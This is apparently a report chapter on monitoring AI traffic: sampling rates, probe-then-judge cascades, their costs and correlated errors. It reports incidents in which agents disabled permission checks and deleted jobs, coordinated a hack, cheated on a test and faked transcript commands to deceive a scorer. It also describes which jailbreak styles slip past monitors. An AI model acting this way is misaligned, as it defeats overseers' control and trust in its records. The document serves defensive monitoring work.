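No major AI developer appears to rely on random sampling alone. Anthropic has come closest, for some of its internal traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists how much of each kind the company's after-the-fact monitors read:

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---:|
| Output from common agent software, where the model reasons at length | 100% |
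| Tool calls with significant effects, by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other output with long reasoning and tool use | 5% |
| Other traffic with tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

These monitors are capable models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8. The higher rates go to the agents that could do the most damage. This is a sensible way to divide a limited budget, although Anthropic may have had reasons other than cost. A second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read.

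When 0.2% of trajectories are sampled, each harmful one found represents about 500 in the full traffic. Finding three would suggest about 1,500 cases, with a 95% interval from roughly 300 to 4,400. A single incident would have a one in 500 chance of being sampled, and an agent would have to misbehave about 1,500 times before the developer had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. According to the commentary, the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened on traffic sampled at this rate.

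Anthropic couldn't sample some of its internal AI traffic because it wasn't logging it. One employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models.

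OpenAI monitors nearly all the traffic from its internal coding agents rather than relying on a sample. According to IT Brief Australia, less than 0.1% goes unmonitored, mostly in unusual or local setups.

Businesses that build on other companies' models sample to save money. Databricks' *Set up production monitoring*, a guide for users of its data platform, recommends running safety and security checks on all traffic but complex language-model judges on only 5–20%. Splunk's *The Tokenomics of Trust* puts the usual share at 10% or less, because using a top model as a judge costs nearly as much as the work being judged. Splunk sells a cheaper way to score every run, so it has a reason to make sampling look inadequate. It is right that a 10% sample misses about 90% of the bad runs, but a business that only wants to know whether its product is getting worse can learn that from 10% of a large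 volume of traffic.

### What a deep reading costs

A smaller sample leaves more money for each check, and some incidents are too complicated for a single pass by a judge to reveal much. One example is the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a rare public figure for the cost of studying such a case properly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They used about $400,000 of model calls, which OpenAI provided free.

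The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. The investigation cost roughly $300 per transcript, including the work on the messages. At that price, a random audit of 30,000 trajectories would cost about $9 million, while checking each of them at a cent apiece would cost $300 in total. OpenAI had picked METR's transcripts by searching for signs of the attack and of the agents' message board, so the investigation gives a price for in-depth review but doesn't show how well random selection would have worked.

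For that money, METR learned much that it could have missed by reading one trajectory at a time. It traced messages from the agents that wrote them to those that read them, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so some worked out how to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, all small-scale.

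Even at this price, the verdicts weren't fully reliable. METR had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The search for faked commands also missed some that came from the agent that had started the message board. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but people couldn't have read so much in six days.

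METR used small random samples to check parts of this work. To find out whether it had the right transcripts, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 can support a claim like that because, if every message had a match, the rule of three would put the missing share below about 3%.

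Another sample was too small to give a precise estimate. To measure how far one agent's influence had spread, METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received assignments that could be traced back to it. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share among all the other agents runs from 15% to 49%.

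## The case for escalating only suspicious outputs

A strong judge that reads random outputs spends almost all its time on harmless ones. In the running example, it needs about 11,000 checks to catch one harmful output. If it reads only outputs that a cheap monitor has flagged, it needs about 186.

A cascade therefore reserves deep checks for suspicious outputs instead of wasting most of them on harmless ones. Engineers used cascades long before anyone monitored chatbots.

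### A face detector from 2001

In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) wanted an ordinary computer to find faces in video. A face can appear anywhere and at any size, so a detector has to examine about 50,000 overlapping windows in each image. At 15 images a second, that is 750,000 windows a second, and nearly all of them contain no face.

Viola and Jones's full detector used more than 6,000 features, each comparing the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Computing all of them for every window would have taken far too long, so they split the features into 38 stages and discarded a window as soon as any stage rejected it.

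The first stage used two features. One checks whether the eyes are darker than the cheeks, and the other whether they are darker than the bridge of the nose. Together they take about 60 processor instructions. On the validation images, this stage passed every face and 40% of the windows without one. It passes too many non-faces to work as a face detector alone, but it removed 60% of the work for later stages with very little computation. On a test with 507 faces and 75 million windows, the whole cascade computed an average of ten features per window.

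Viola and Jones explain in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that each stage of a cascade needs very high recall more than a low overall error rate. No later stage can recover a face that an earlier one has rejected. Their detector found over 90% of faces with a false positive rate of one in a million. If its 38 stages had all performed equally, each would have passed 99.7% of faces and about 70% of everything else. If each stage had passed only 99% of faces, the cascade would have lost almost a third of them.

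Cascades for AI outputs usually have only two stages, so each stage can miss more harmful outputs than in a longer cascade with the same overall recall. Two stages with 95% recall each would catch about 90% of harmful outputs if their errors were independent.

### Why the first stage can afford many false flags

By the earlier formula, a cascade costs c + eS per output, where c is the cost of the cheap monitor's check, e is the share of outputs it escalates, and S is the cost of having the judge check one output. When harm is rare, one more percentage point of false positives adds only 1% of the cost of running the judge on every output.

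A false alarm does less harm when it sends an output to the judge than when it makes the service refuse the request. Suppose the developer in the running example lowers the cheap monitor's threshold so that it flags 10% of harmless outputs instead of 1%. If the service refused whatever the monitor flagged, it would refuse about 100,000 of every million harmless requests, up from 10,000. In a cascade, the judge reads those 100,000 outputs and wrongly confirms about 100 of them, up from 10. With the lower threshold, the cascade uses 90,000 more units of computing but wrongly refuses only about 90 more requests.

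Probes benefit a lot from this freedom to accept more false positives. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of these conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe did much better at false positive rates of 20–40%, which no service could tolerate if every flag led to a refusal.

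Such a loose probe would send the judge much of the traffic, but a middle stage can reduce that. With the looser threshold and 90% recall, the example's two-stage cascade costs about 110,000 units and catches 81 of the 100 harmful outputs. Suppose the developer adds a mid-sized classifier that costs 0.1 units per check, flags 95% of the harmful outputs it reads and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The judge then reads about 10,000 outputs instead of 100,000. The total cost falls to about 30,000 units, and the cascade still catches 77 harmful outputs.

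These calculations assume that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for testing computer security, notes that the likelihood ratios of two independent monitors multiply. In the running example, with the original threshold, a flag from the cheap monitor has a ratio of 60 and one from the judge has a ratio of 900, which multiply to 54,000. That raises the odds of harm from 1 to 9,999 to about 5.4 to 1, so 84% of the outputs that both monitors flag are harmful. But if the judge repeats the first monitor's mistakes, its ratio falls to 1 and the money spent on it is wasted. *Agentic Security* warns that two stages tend to fail on the same inputs if they are the same kind of model with different prompts.

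Some overlap in errors is hard to avoid, because a harmless output that a cheap monitor wrongly flags is often difficult for the judge too. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless cybersecurity questions in the tests by Kramár and colleagues, and a probe that looks for cyberattacks will escalate many such questions. If all 9,999 harmless outputs that the cheap monitor escalates in the example were like those questions, Flash would wrongly confirm about 1,400 of them, rather than the 10 in the example.

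The judge also has to be good enough to overrule the first stage. *SilentCall* (2026) studies AI agents that someone has secretly trained to make malicious tool calls. A fast classifier caught every malicious call in 4 milliseconds, but it also flagged 16.35% of harmless ones, which is too many to block. Adding a judge with 2 billion parameters cut this to 1.73% without missing any malicious calls, though it took 520 milliseconds per call. A judge with 0.8 billion parameters cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. A judge that reads only flagged outputs and makes the final decision can remove flags but not add them, so a weak judge lowers recall.

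### A probe in front of a full-sized classifier

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much compute a cascade saves when its second stage uses as much as it reasonably could. Their second stage was a classifier built from a model the same size as the guarded one, so running it on every prompt would have doubled the compute used. They put different low-compute monitors in front of it and varied how many prompts each escalated.

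The two best first stages were the moving-average probe and the hybrid that retrains only the model's last layer. Each cut the cost by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing detection of prompts about biological weapons.

The cost formula explains why the choice between the probe and the hybrid depends on the total overhead. With the illustrative figures given earlier (0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the hybrid), a total overhead of 10% lets the probe escalate 9.9% of prompts and the hybrid 5.75%. The hybrid is more accurate, so it needs fewer escalations. At a total of 5%, the probe can still escalate 4.9% of prompts, but the hybrid can escalate only 0.75%. Below 5%, the probe was the better first stage.

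At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than the full-sized classifier alone. This is surprising, because a weaker monitor filters what reaches the stronger one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the two make different mistakes, so a loose first stage removes many harmless prompts that the classifier would have wrongly flagged and very few harmful ones. The developer can then lower the second stage's threshold and catch more harmful prompts with the same number of false flags.

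Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous, so a probe would probably escalate fewer prompts in ordinary use and save more. But nobody had tried to attack the cascade, and an attacker who could reliably fool the probe would keep their prompts from reaching the second stage.

### How Anthropic made its classifiers 40 times cheaper

Anthropic made the same change to its production system in steps, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report what each step saved. The system started with the exchange classifier, which read every prompt and reply.

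The first cascade used two new classifiers. The first stage was an internal model about a third the size of the second, which was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier attack tests, and it escalated about 10% of traffic.

By the earlier arithmetic, the first stage made up 77% of the bill, so escalating nothing would have cut the bill by only 23%. Saving more required making the first stage cheaper.

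The researchers replaced it with the probe that escalated 5.5% of traffic. The probe uses almost no extra compute and reads activations from every layer of the guarded model while the model writes.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Approximate overhead on the guarded model | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 23% | 0.073% |
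| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 35% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 6% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The overhead column is an estimate that applies the 23% Anthropic reported for its original system to the relative costs.

The probe cascade costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving comes from the cascade design. Basing the second stage on a newer model and running it more efficiently cut that stage's cost to about a third. Using it on only a small share of the traffic accounts for the remaining factor of about 14. For the earlier cascade, the same split gives a factor of only 1.8 from escalation. The cost formula predicts 2.3, and the difference may come from rounding in the published figures.

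Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe cascade on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its results. The cascade would have refused 0.05% of requests. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the full cascade would refuse about 500, so refusing everything the probe escalated would turn away 110 times as many requests.

The paper compares the probe cascade's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of Anthropic's original system. This overstates the improvement, because a later rebuild of that system refused only 0.073%. The probe cascade also refused slightly more than the cascade it replaced, at 500 requests per million instead of 360. That seems a fair exchange for an eightfold saving, though the two refusal rates come from different periods.

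The probe keeps some influence after it escalates an exchange. The system combines the two raw scores (before their conversion to probabilities) as

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. The classifier's score narrowly outweighs the probe's, and a stronger signal from the probe would have changed the result. Averaging helps because the two use different information. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, at a lower cost.

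On those recorded attacks, a probe cascade stopped more than the classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing, which corresponds to escalating about 1% of exchanges. In production the probe escalated 5.5%, which cut computing about 18-fold. Laboratory figures are a risky basis for a budget because the share of traffic that looks suspicious depends on what customers ask about and how cautiously the developer sets the threshold.

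The first stage can screen for a topic instead of for harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that OpenAI's system for GPT-5 starts with a fast classifier that only decides whether a conversation is about biology. A more expensive monitor then checks the ones that are. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, but a company with many biologists among its customers would have to escalate a lot of harmless work.

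### Letting the probe settle the clear cases

A cascade can also save money at the other end of the scale by not asking the judge about outputs that are obviously harmful. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the prompt counts as harmless.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the prompt counts as an attack.
- If the score is between them, a Gemini model decides.

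When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe alone (2.6%) or Flash alone (2.0%). According to the paper, a cascade can also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, deferring 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. The cascade that costs a fiftieth as much must therefore defer either a smaller share of prompts or prompts that are shorter than average.

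The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash. The researchers also chose the best settings by looking at the test results, which probably makes the cascade look slightly more accurate than it is. The saving is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, because it would be worth having even if the cascade only matched Flash.

Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, presumably because the probe had been right about many of the clear cases that Flash got wrong. For any given budget, a cascade with Flash as the judge also did better than one with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the researchers treated Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

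The upper threshold would save little on ordinary traffic. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, an output is as likely to be harmful as harmless only when its score has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. Few scores from a cheap monitor are that informative, so a service that wanted to avoid refusing harmless users would still have to send nearly all its suspicious outputs to the judge.

### Escalating the uncertain middle

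McKenzie and colleagues also escalated the cases where the probe was least certain, but they defined uncertainty by rank. They scored a batch of conversations with the probe and sent the k% closest to the median score to a language model. For those conversations, they averaged the probe's and the language model's scores to get the final score. They also tried sending the conversations with the highest or lowest scores, but sending those near the median worked most consistently.

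The cascade performed as well as running the language model on everything, for a half to a third of the cost. For example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did as well when it read only the most uncertain 40% of conversations as when it read all of them. Even models that did worse than the probe on their own improved its results, which suggests they made different mistakes from the probe. With the strongest judge, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the cascade was much cheaper than the judge alone but never better.

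The rule works in these tests because half of the conversations in each set were high-stakes, so the median score falls roughly where the two groups meet. The probe makes most of its mistakes there. In traffic where one output in 10,000 is harmful, the output with the median score is an ordinary one. A developer who escalated the middle 10% would send the judge the outputs from the 45th to the 55th percentile, but not the highest-scoring ones, which are the most suspicious.

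For live traffic, a developer should therefore set thresholds on the score itself, as Anthropic and Google did. When harm is rare and the judge must confirm every harmful output caught, escalating the highest-scoring outputs first finds the most harm per check, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

### Predicting when the judge will help

An uncertain probe doesn't necessarily need a judge, because the judge may be wrong about the same case. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, try to predict how much the judge would improve the answer. They call this the delegation value. For an output x with the correct label y, it is

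v = P_judge(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

which is the probability the judge gives to the correct label minus the probability the probe gives to it. A value of +1 means that the judge completely corrects the probe. A negative value means that the judge would make the answer worse.

One of their examples is a routine report on a wrist scan, which is labeled low-stakes. The probe gave it a 5% chance of being high-stakes, but the judge put the chance near 100%. The delegation value is therefore about 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, and the developer would have paid to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The uncertainty rule would have sent the report to the judge, because its score was among the closest to the median in its batch.

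In another example, a user asks how to damage someone's car and the assistant explains how to puncture a tyre. The probe classified this as low-stakes with high confidence, so the uncertainty rule did not escalate it. The judge's classification was correct, and the delegation value was +1.

A developer can't calculate the delegation value for live traffic because the correct labels are unknown. Pona and colleagues calculated it for 1,380 labelled conversations and trained a second probe to predict it from the same activations as the first. On live traffic, the first probe scores every output for risk and the second predicts whether using the judge would help. If that prediction is above a threshold, the judge scores the output and its score replaces the first probe's. Both probes are nearly free to run, so the second adds little to the cost.

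The main test used Gemma 3 27B as the judge and probes on a much smaller Llama model. With a budget that let the judge read 35% of conversations, the new method improved on the uncertainty rule by 4.0 points of AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one, with 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking. The new method therefore ranked about four more of every hundred such pairs correctly. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

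Nearly all of this improvement came from choosing better conversations to send to the judge. When both methods had to send the same number from each batch, the new method still scored 3.8 AUROC points higher.

The difference is clearer with a weak judge. Pona and colleagues repeated the test with the small Llama model itself as the judge, which was worse than the probe on average in all four datasets. In each dataset, the second probe still found conversations where the judge helped. At a 35% budget, the new method beat the uncertainty rule by 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. At an 80% budget, the uncertainty rule had to send 80% of conversations to the weak judge. The new method did better and stopped at about 35%, since more calls didn't improve its results.

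### A guarantee on the budget

A developer who ranks a batch of outputs by uncertainty has to wait until the batch is complete. An uncertainty threshold lets the developer decide whether to escalate each output as it arrives, but the number of escalations then depends on the traffic. A threshold that escalated 30% of a small test set might easily escalate 33% of real traffic.

Pona and colleagues choose the threshold with a statistical procedure that limits this risk. It uses conversations that played no part in training the probes:

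1. Start with 100 possible thresholds. On one set of held-out conversations, discard any threshold that costs more than another without performing better.
2. Take the strictest threshold that remains and count how many conversations it escalates in a second held-out set.
3. Calculate the chance of so low a count if the true escalation rate were just over the budget. If the chance is 10% or less, accept the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise, stop.
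4. Of the accepted thresholds, use the one that performed best on the first set.

The second set had about 555 conversations. With a budget of 30%, a threshold would pass if it escalated no more than about 152 of them, or 27%. The three-point gap allows for sampling error. Testing from strict to loose and stopping at the first failure also makes a developer less likely to accept a bad threshold by chance than testing all 100 separately would.

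The method guarantees that the true escalation rate will stay within the budget at least 90% of the time. In 500 random repetitions with a 30% budget, the rate exceeded the budget in 3% of trials with the strong judge and 4% with the weak one. The guarantee holds only if live traffic resembles the held-out conversations, so it could suddenly fail if a new product brought in many security researchers.

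The same procedure can guarantee a minimum accuracy and then look for the lowest cost. With a target of at least 80% accuracy, the threshold it chose fell short in 5.6% of trials. A simpler method, which accepted any threshold that looked accurate enough on the held-out data, fell short in 43.6%. The safer method cost more because it escalated 45% of conversations on average, compared with 21% for the simpler one. In a third of trials, it found no threshold it could guarantee.

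An accuracy guarantee would be useless for rare harm. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. The developer would need a guarantee on recall instead, which would require collecting many harmful examples that resemble real ones.

Like the uncertainty rule, the delegation value has been tested only on sets that are half high-stakes. It gives the same credit for correcting a harmless output's score as for catching a harmful output the probe missed. In ordinary traffic, almost all possible corrections would be to harmless outputs, and many would be as trivial as lowering a score from 5% to 0%. A developer would probably have to give missed harm much more weight before training the second probe. The budget guarantee doesn't have this problem. It only involves counting escalations, so the developer can calibrate it on unlabelled ordinary traffic.

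### When the judge alone does better

Some cascades detect less than their second stage would alone. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) put a classifier with 147 million parameters in front of a judge with 8 billion and tested the pair on unsafe text in several languages. The cascade performed better than the classifier alone but worse than the judge alone. It improved as the classifier escalated more cases, but it was still worse than the judge alone even when more than half of the cases were escalated.

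Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, gives a closer comparison, using a small cybersecurity model that can act as both stages. In its fast mode, the model scores a request in about 8 milliseconds without generating any text, while in its slow mode it writes out a verdict. The test had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, all worded like jailbreaks.

| Monitor | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Requests needing a written verdict |
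|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast score alone | 88.9% | 6.7% | none |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% | about 34% |
| Written verdict on everything | 96.6% | 14.3% | 100% |

The paper first tested the written verdicts on a subset of 510 requests, where they caught 96.7% of the harmful ones. A later run on the full set gave almost the same result. When all three methods ran on the same 510 requests, the cascade caught 279 of the 300 harmful ones and the written verdicts caught 289. The cascade also flagged 32 harmless requests, and the written verdicts flagged 30.

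Part of this gap comes from an odd choice of thresholds. The cascade produced a written verdict when the fast score was between 0.3 and 0.7, but it flagged all other requests that scored above 0.2. A request scoring 0.25 was therefore flagged without a second check, while a more suspicious one scoring 0.35 could still be cleared. Producing written verdicts for scores between 0.2 and 0.3 as well might have removed some of the false flags, at a somewhat higher cost.

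The cascade also loses little recall for the money it saves. On a service with 100 harmful outputs in a million, catching 96.6% of them instead of 94.4% would mean about two more catches. If the cascade escalated a third of the traffic, as it did in this test, those two catches would take another 660,000 written verdicts, or about 300,000 each. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer requests that look like jailbreaks, so the cascade would probably escalate less of it, and each extra catch would take even more verdicts.

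Mayoral-Vilches tried the same design on many other tasks and found a fairly consistent pattern. The cascade beat both of its parts when they were about equally good and made different mistakes. In reviewing code for vulnerabilities, for example, it was 1.4 percentage points better than the slow mode. It did badly when the slow mode was the weaker part. In detecting whether a model had refused a request, the fast score alone was right 96.5% of the time, but sending the uncertain cases to the slow mode, which was right only about 77% of the time, reduced accuracy to 82.3%. A developer can avoid this by testing the second-stage judge on the cases the first stage would send it, since a good average score on all traffic doesn't show that it can handle the hard ones.

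## How much harm the cheap monitor lets through

In a cascade, the strong judge reads only the outputs that the cheap monitor escalates, so the cascade can't catch a larger share of harmful outputs than the monitor does, however good the judge is.

In the running example, the cheap monitor flags 60 of the 100 harmful outputs and the judge confirms 54 of them. A perfect judge would confirm all 60, but the other 40 would still get through. The developer gains more from improving the cheap monitor than from improving the judge. Raising the monitor's recall by five percentage points would catch 4.5 more harmful outputs, while raising the judge's recall by the same amount would catch three more.

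Running the judge on everything would catch 90, which is 36 more than the cascade catches. Anyone who prefers the cascade has to argue that those 36 aren't worth the extra cost, or that the cascade would catch most of them with a better cheap monitor.

### When both monitors miss the same outputs

Developers often look for monitors that make different mistakes. In a cascade, this helps with false alarms but not with missed harm.

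As Gorbett, Shaham and Jana show in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), the rate at which two models make the same mistake depends on each model's error rate and on the correlation between their errors. If the cheap monitor misses a share m₁ of harmful outputs, the judge misses a share m₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

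The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the monitors' similar weaknesses. In the running example, m₁ is 0.4 and m₂ is 0.1, so independent monitors would both miss 4 of the 100 harmful outputs. Even monitors with similar weaknesses can't both miss more than 10, because the judge misses only 10.

| Overlap between the misses | Missed by both | Caught by the cascade | Caught if either monitor's flag counts |
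|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Independent | 4 | 54 | 96 |
| Correlation of 0.28 | 8 | 58 | 92 |
| Cheap monitor misses everything the judge misses | 10 | 60 | 90 |

The cascade does best in the last row, where the judge never rejects a correct flag. The rule in the last column does best when the misses don't overlap, but it requires the judge to read everything, and it acts on the cheap monitor's 9,999 false flags.

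Shared false alarms do far more damage to a cascade. The cascade wrongly flags about 10 harmless outputs in a million if the two monitors' false alarms are independent, but 1,000 if the cheap monitor escalates every harmless output that the judge would wrongly flag.

### How different a probe's errors are

A cascade can even outperform its judge alone when the two stages raise false alarms on different prompts, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found at some settings. In a made-up example, the judge alone catches 90% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A first stage that escalates 99% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones lets the judge use a looser threshold. The judge can now wrongly flag 1% of the harmless prompts it reads, and the total false positive rate stays at 0.1%. If the looser threshold raises the judge's recall to 95%, the cascade catches 94% of harmful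 prompts.

The gain depends on a loose first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that with a strict first stage, the cascade can do worse than that stage alone.

Anthropic's probe and text classifier also make different mistakes, so averaging their scores stops more attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested both on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose attacks they had never used for training. They set each monitor's threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the smaller of two separate classifiers and slightly more than against the larger one.

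The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for averaging the two scores, which slightly inflates the combined result, though equal weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the classifiers did.

Gorbett and colleagues found less reason to expect probes to make independent errors. They tested 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. The errors of probes on two different models had an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the models' written answers. Two probes accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for two written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate.

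These results are compatible with Anthropic's because Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with other probes, while Anthropic paired a probe with a classifier that reads text. *Agentic Security* recommends this kind of pairing, where the second stage uses different evidence from the first or comes from a different provider.

Changing provider may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar among models from the same developer and among accurate models. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and for another type of probe that share rose slightly. Adding more judges has a similar problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of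 nine language models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

A low correlation can also be a sign of a bad monitor. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 24 open models on 1,375 programs, 172 of which contained a deliberate backdoor. The better monitors agreed with each other more because they found the same backdoors, while the weak ones disagreed because they made different mistakes. Panels of better monitors improved less on their best member, and no method of choosing panels for low correlation beat using the best monitor alone.

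Jha's panels combined scores on every program, so they weren't cascades, but a similar lesson applies to choosing a first stage. A developer should care mainly about how many harmful outputs the cheap monitor catches at an affordable escalation rate. Low correlation between its errors and the judge's isn't enough, because a monitor that flagged outputs at random would have that too and still be useless.

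### Recall depends on the kind of attack

A monitor's recall can differ greatly between kinds of attack, which a single overall figure doesn't show. The table shows the share of cyberattack prompts that each of four monitors missed in tests by Kramár and colleagues. The first probe is the windowed design they selected. The second came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite and test programs automatically.

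| Kind of attack | Windowed probe | Early AlphaEvolve probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short and plainly worded | 8.6% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Placed in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 7.8% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Built up over several turns | 26.3% | 33.2% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Disguised with public jailbreaks | 2.4% | 42.3% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Rewritten as a story by another model | 42.5% | 28.1% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

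The two probes have almost the same weighted error across all the tests, at 2.6% and 2.9%, but the AlphaEvolve probe missed 42% of the attacks that used public jailbreaks, while the windowed probe missed only 2.4%. A developer who compared only the averages would not see this difference.

The windowed probe missed 7 of the 231 attacks in long prompts and Flash missed 14, a difference that chance could explain. The evidence is clearer that the probe is weaker on conversations with several turns, where it missed 68 of 259 attacks and Flash missed 35. A lack of training data may be partly responsible, since only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were attacks of this kind.

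The share of attacks missed depends as much on the mix of attacks as on the monitor. If half of the attacks are short and plainly worded and half are stories, the windowed probe misses about a quarter of all attacks. If attackers notice that stories work and switch to them, the same probe misses 42%.

The researchers chose the thresholds behind these miss rates for monitors acting alone, and a cascade can use a looser one. The threshold greatly affects the miss rate. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight, the windowed probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 70% of the story attacks instead of 42%.

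One of their rejected designs might make a better first stage than the one they selected. The attention probe that keeps only the highest-scoring token raises too many false flags on long prompts, but it flagged only 1.9% of ordinary short prompts and missed 3.9% of the story attacks. Using it as the first stage for short prompts could raise the cap on recall for story attacks from about 58% to 96%, and the judge would see few ordinary prompts. If Flash were the judge, it would still miss about a fifth of those attacks.

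Kramár and colleagues didn't test that probe as a first stage. It would be a poor fit for a service for security engineers, because it flagged 17% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations on the subject.

### When the test data is too familiar

A developer can easily overestimate a probe's recall by testing it on prompts like those in its training data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes earlier work in which probes learned to recognise trigger words, scored above 98% on familiar data, and then failed on new data.

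A stricter test is to train the probe on every available collection of prompts except one, then test it on the one left out. David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, cite a study in which AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on this test than on familiar data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports an AUROC of 91% for probes on unfamiliar collections, but that figure averages over every possible threshold, including many that no service could use.

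McKenzie and colleagues measured 43% recall for conversations with serious consequences, and David and Fomin's probes had recall in the same range at a false positive rate of 1%. If the cheap monitor in the running example had 43% recall, the cascade would catch 39 harmful outputs instead of 54.

David and Fomin recovered some of the lost performance by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, similar to the question that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added. The instruction raised AUROC by up to about four points, averaged over nine collections. Asking for the labels "A" or "B" with no explanation worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The instruction helped two of the three models tested much more than the third, which had little room to improve.

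Probes can also fail without an attack. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines how typing errors change the activations that probes read, even though the model still largely interprets the request correctly. The change is large at the mistyped token and fades quickly over the following tokens, so a probe that reads its score from a short text added after the user's message is less sensitive to typos.

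### What paid testers found

Recorded attacks don't show how hard a cascade is to defeat on purpose. Anthropic's paid testing, described earlier, also covered its two cascades and offered rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted a serious weakness whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

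| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

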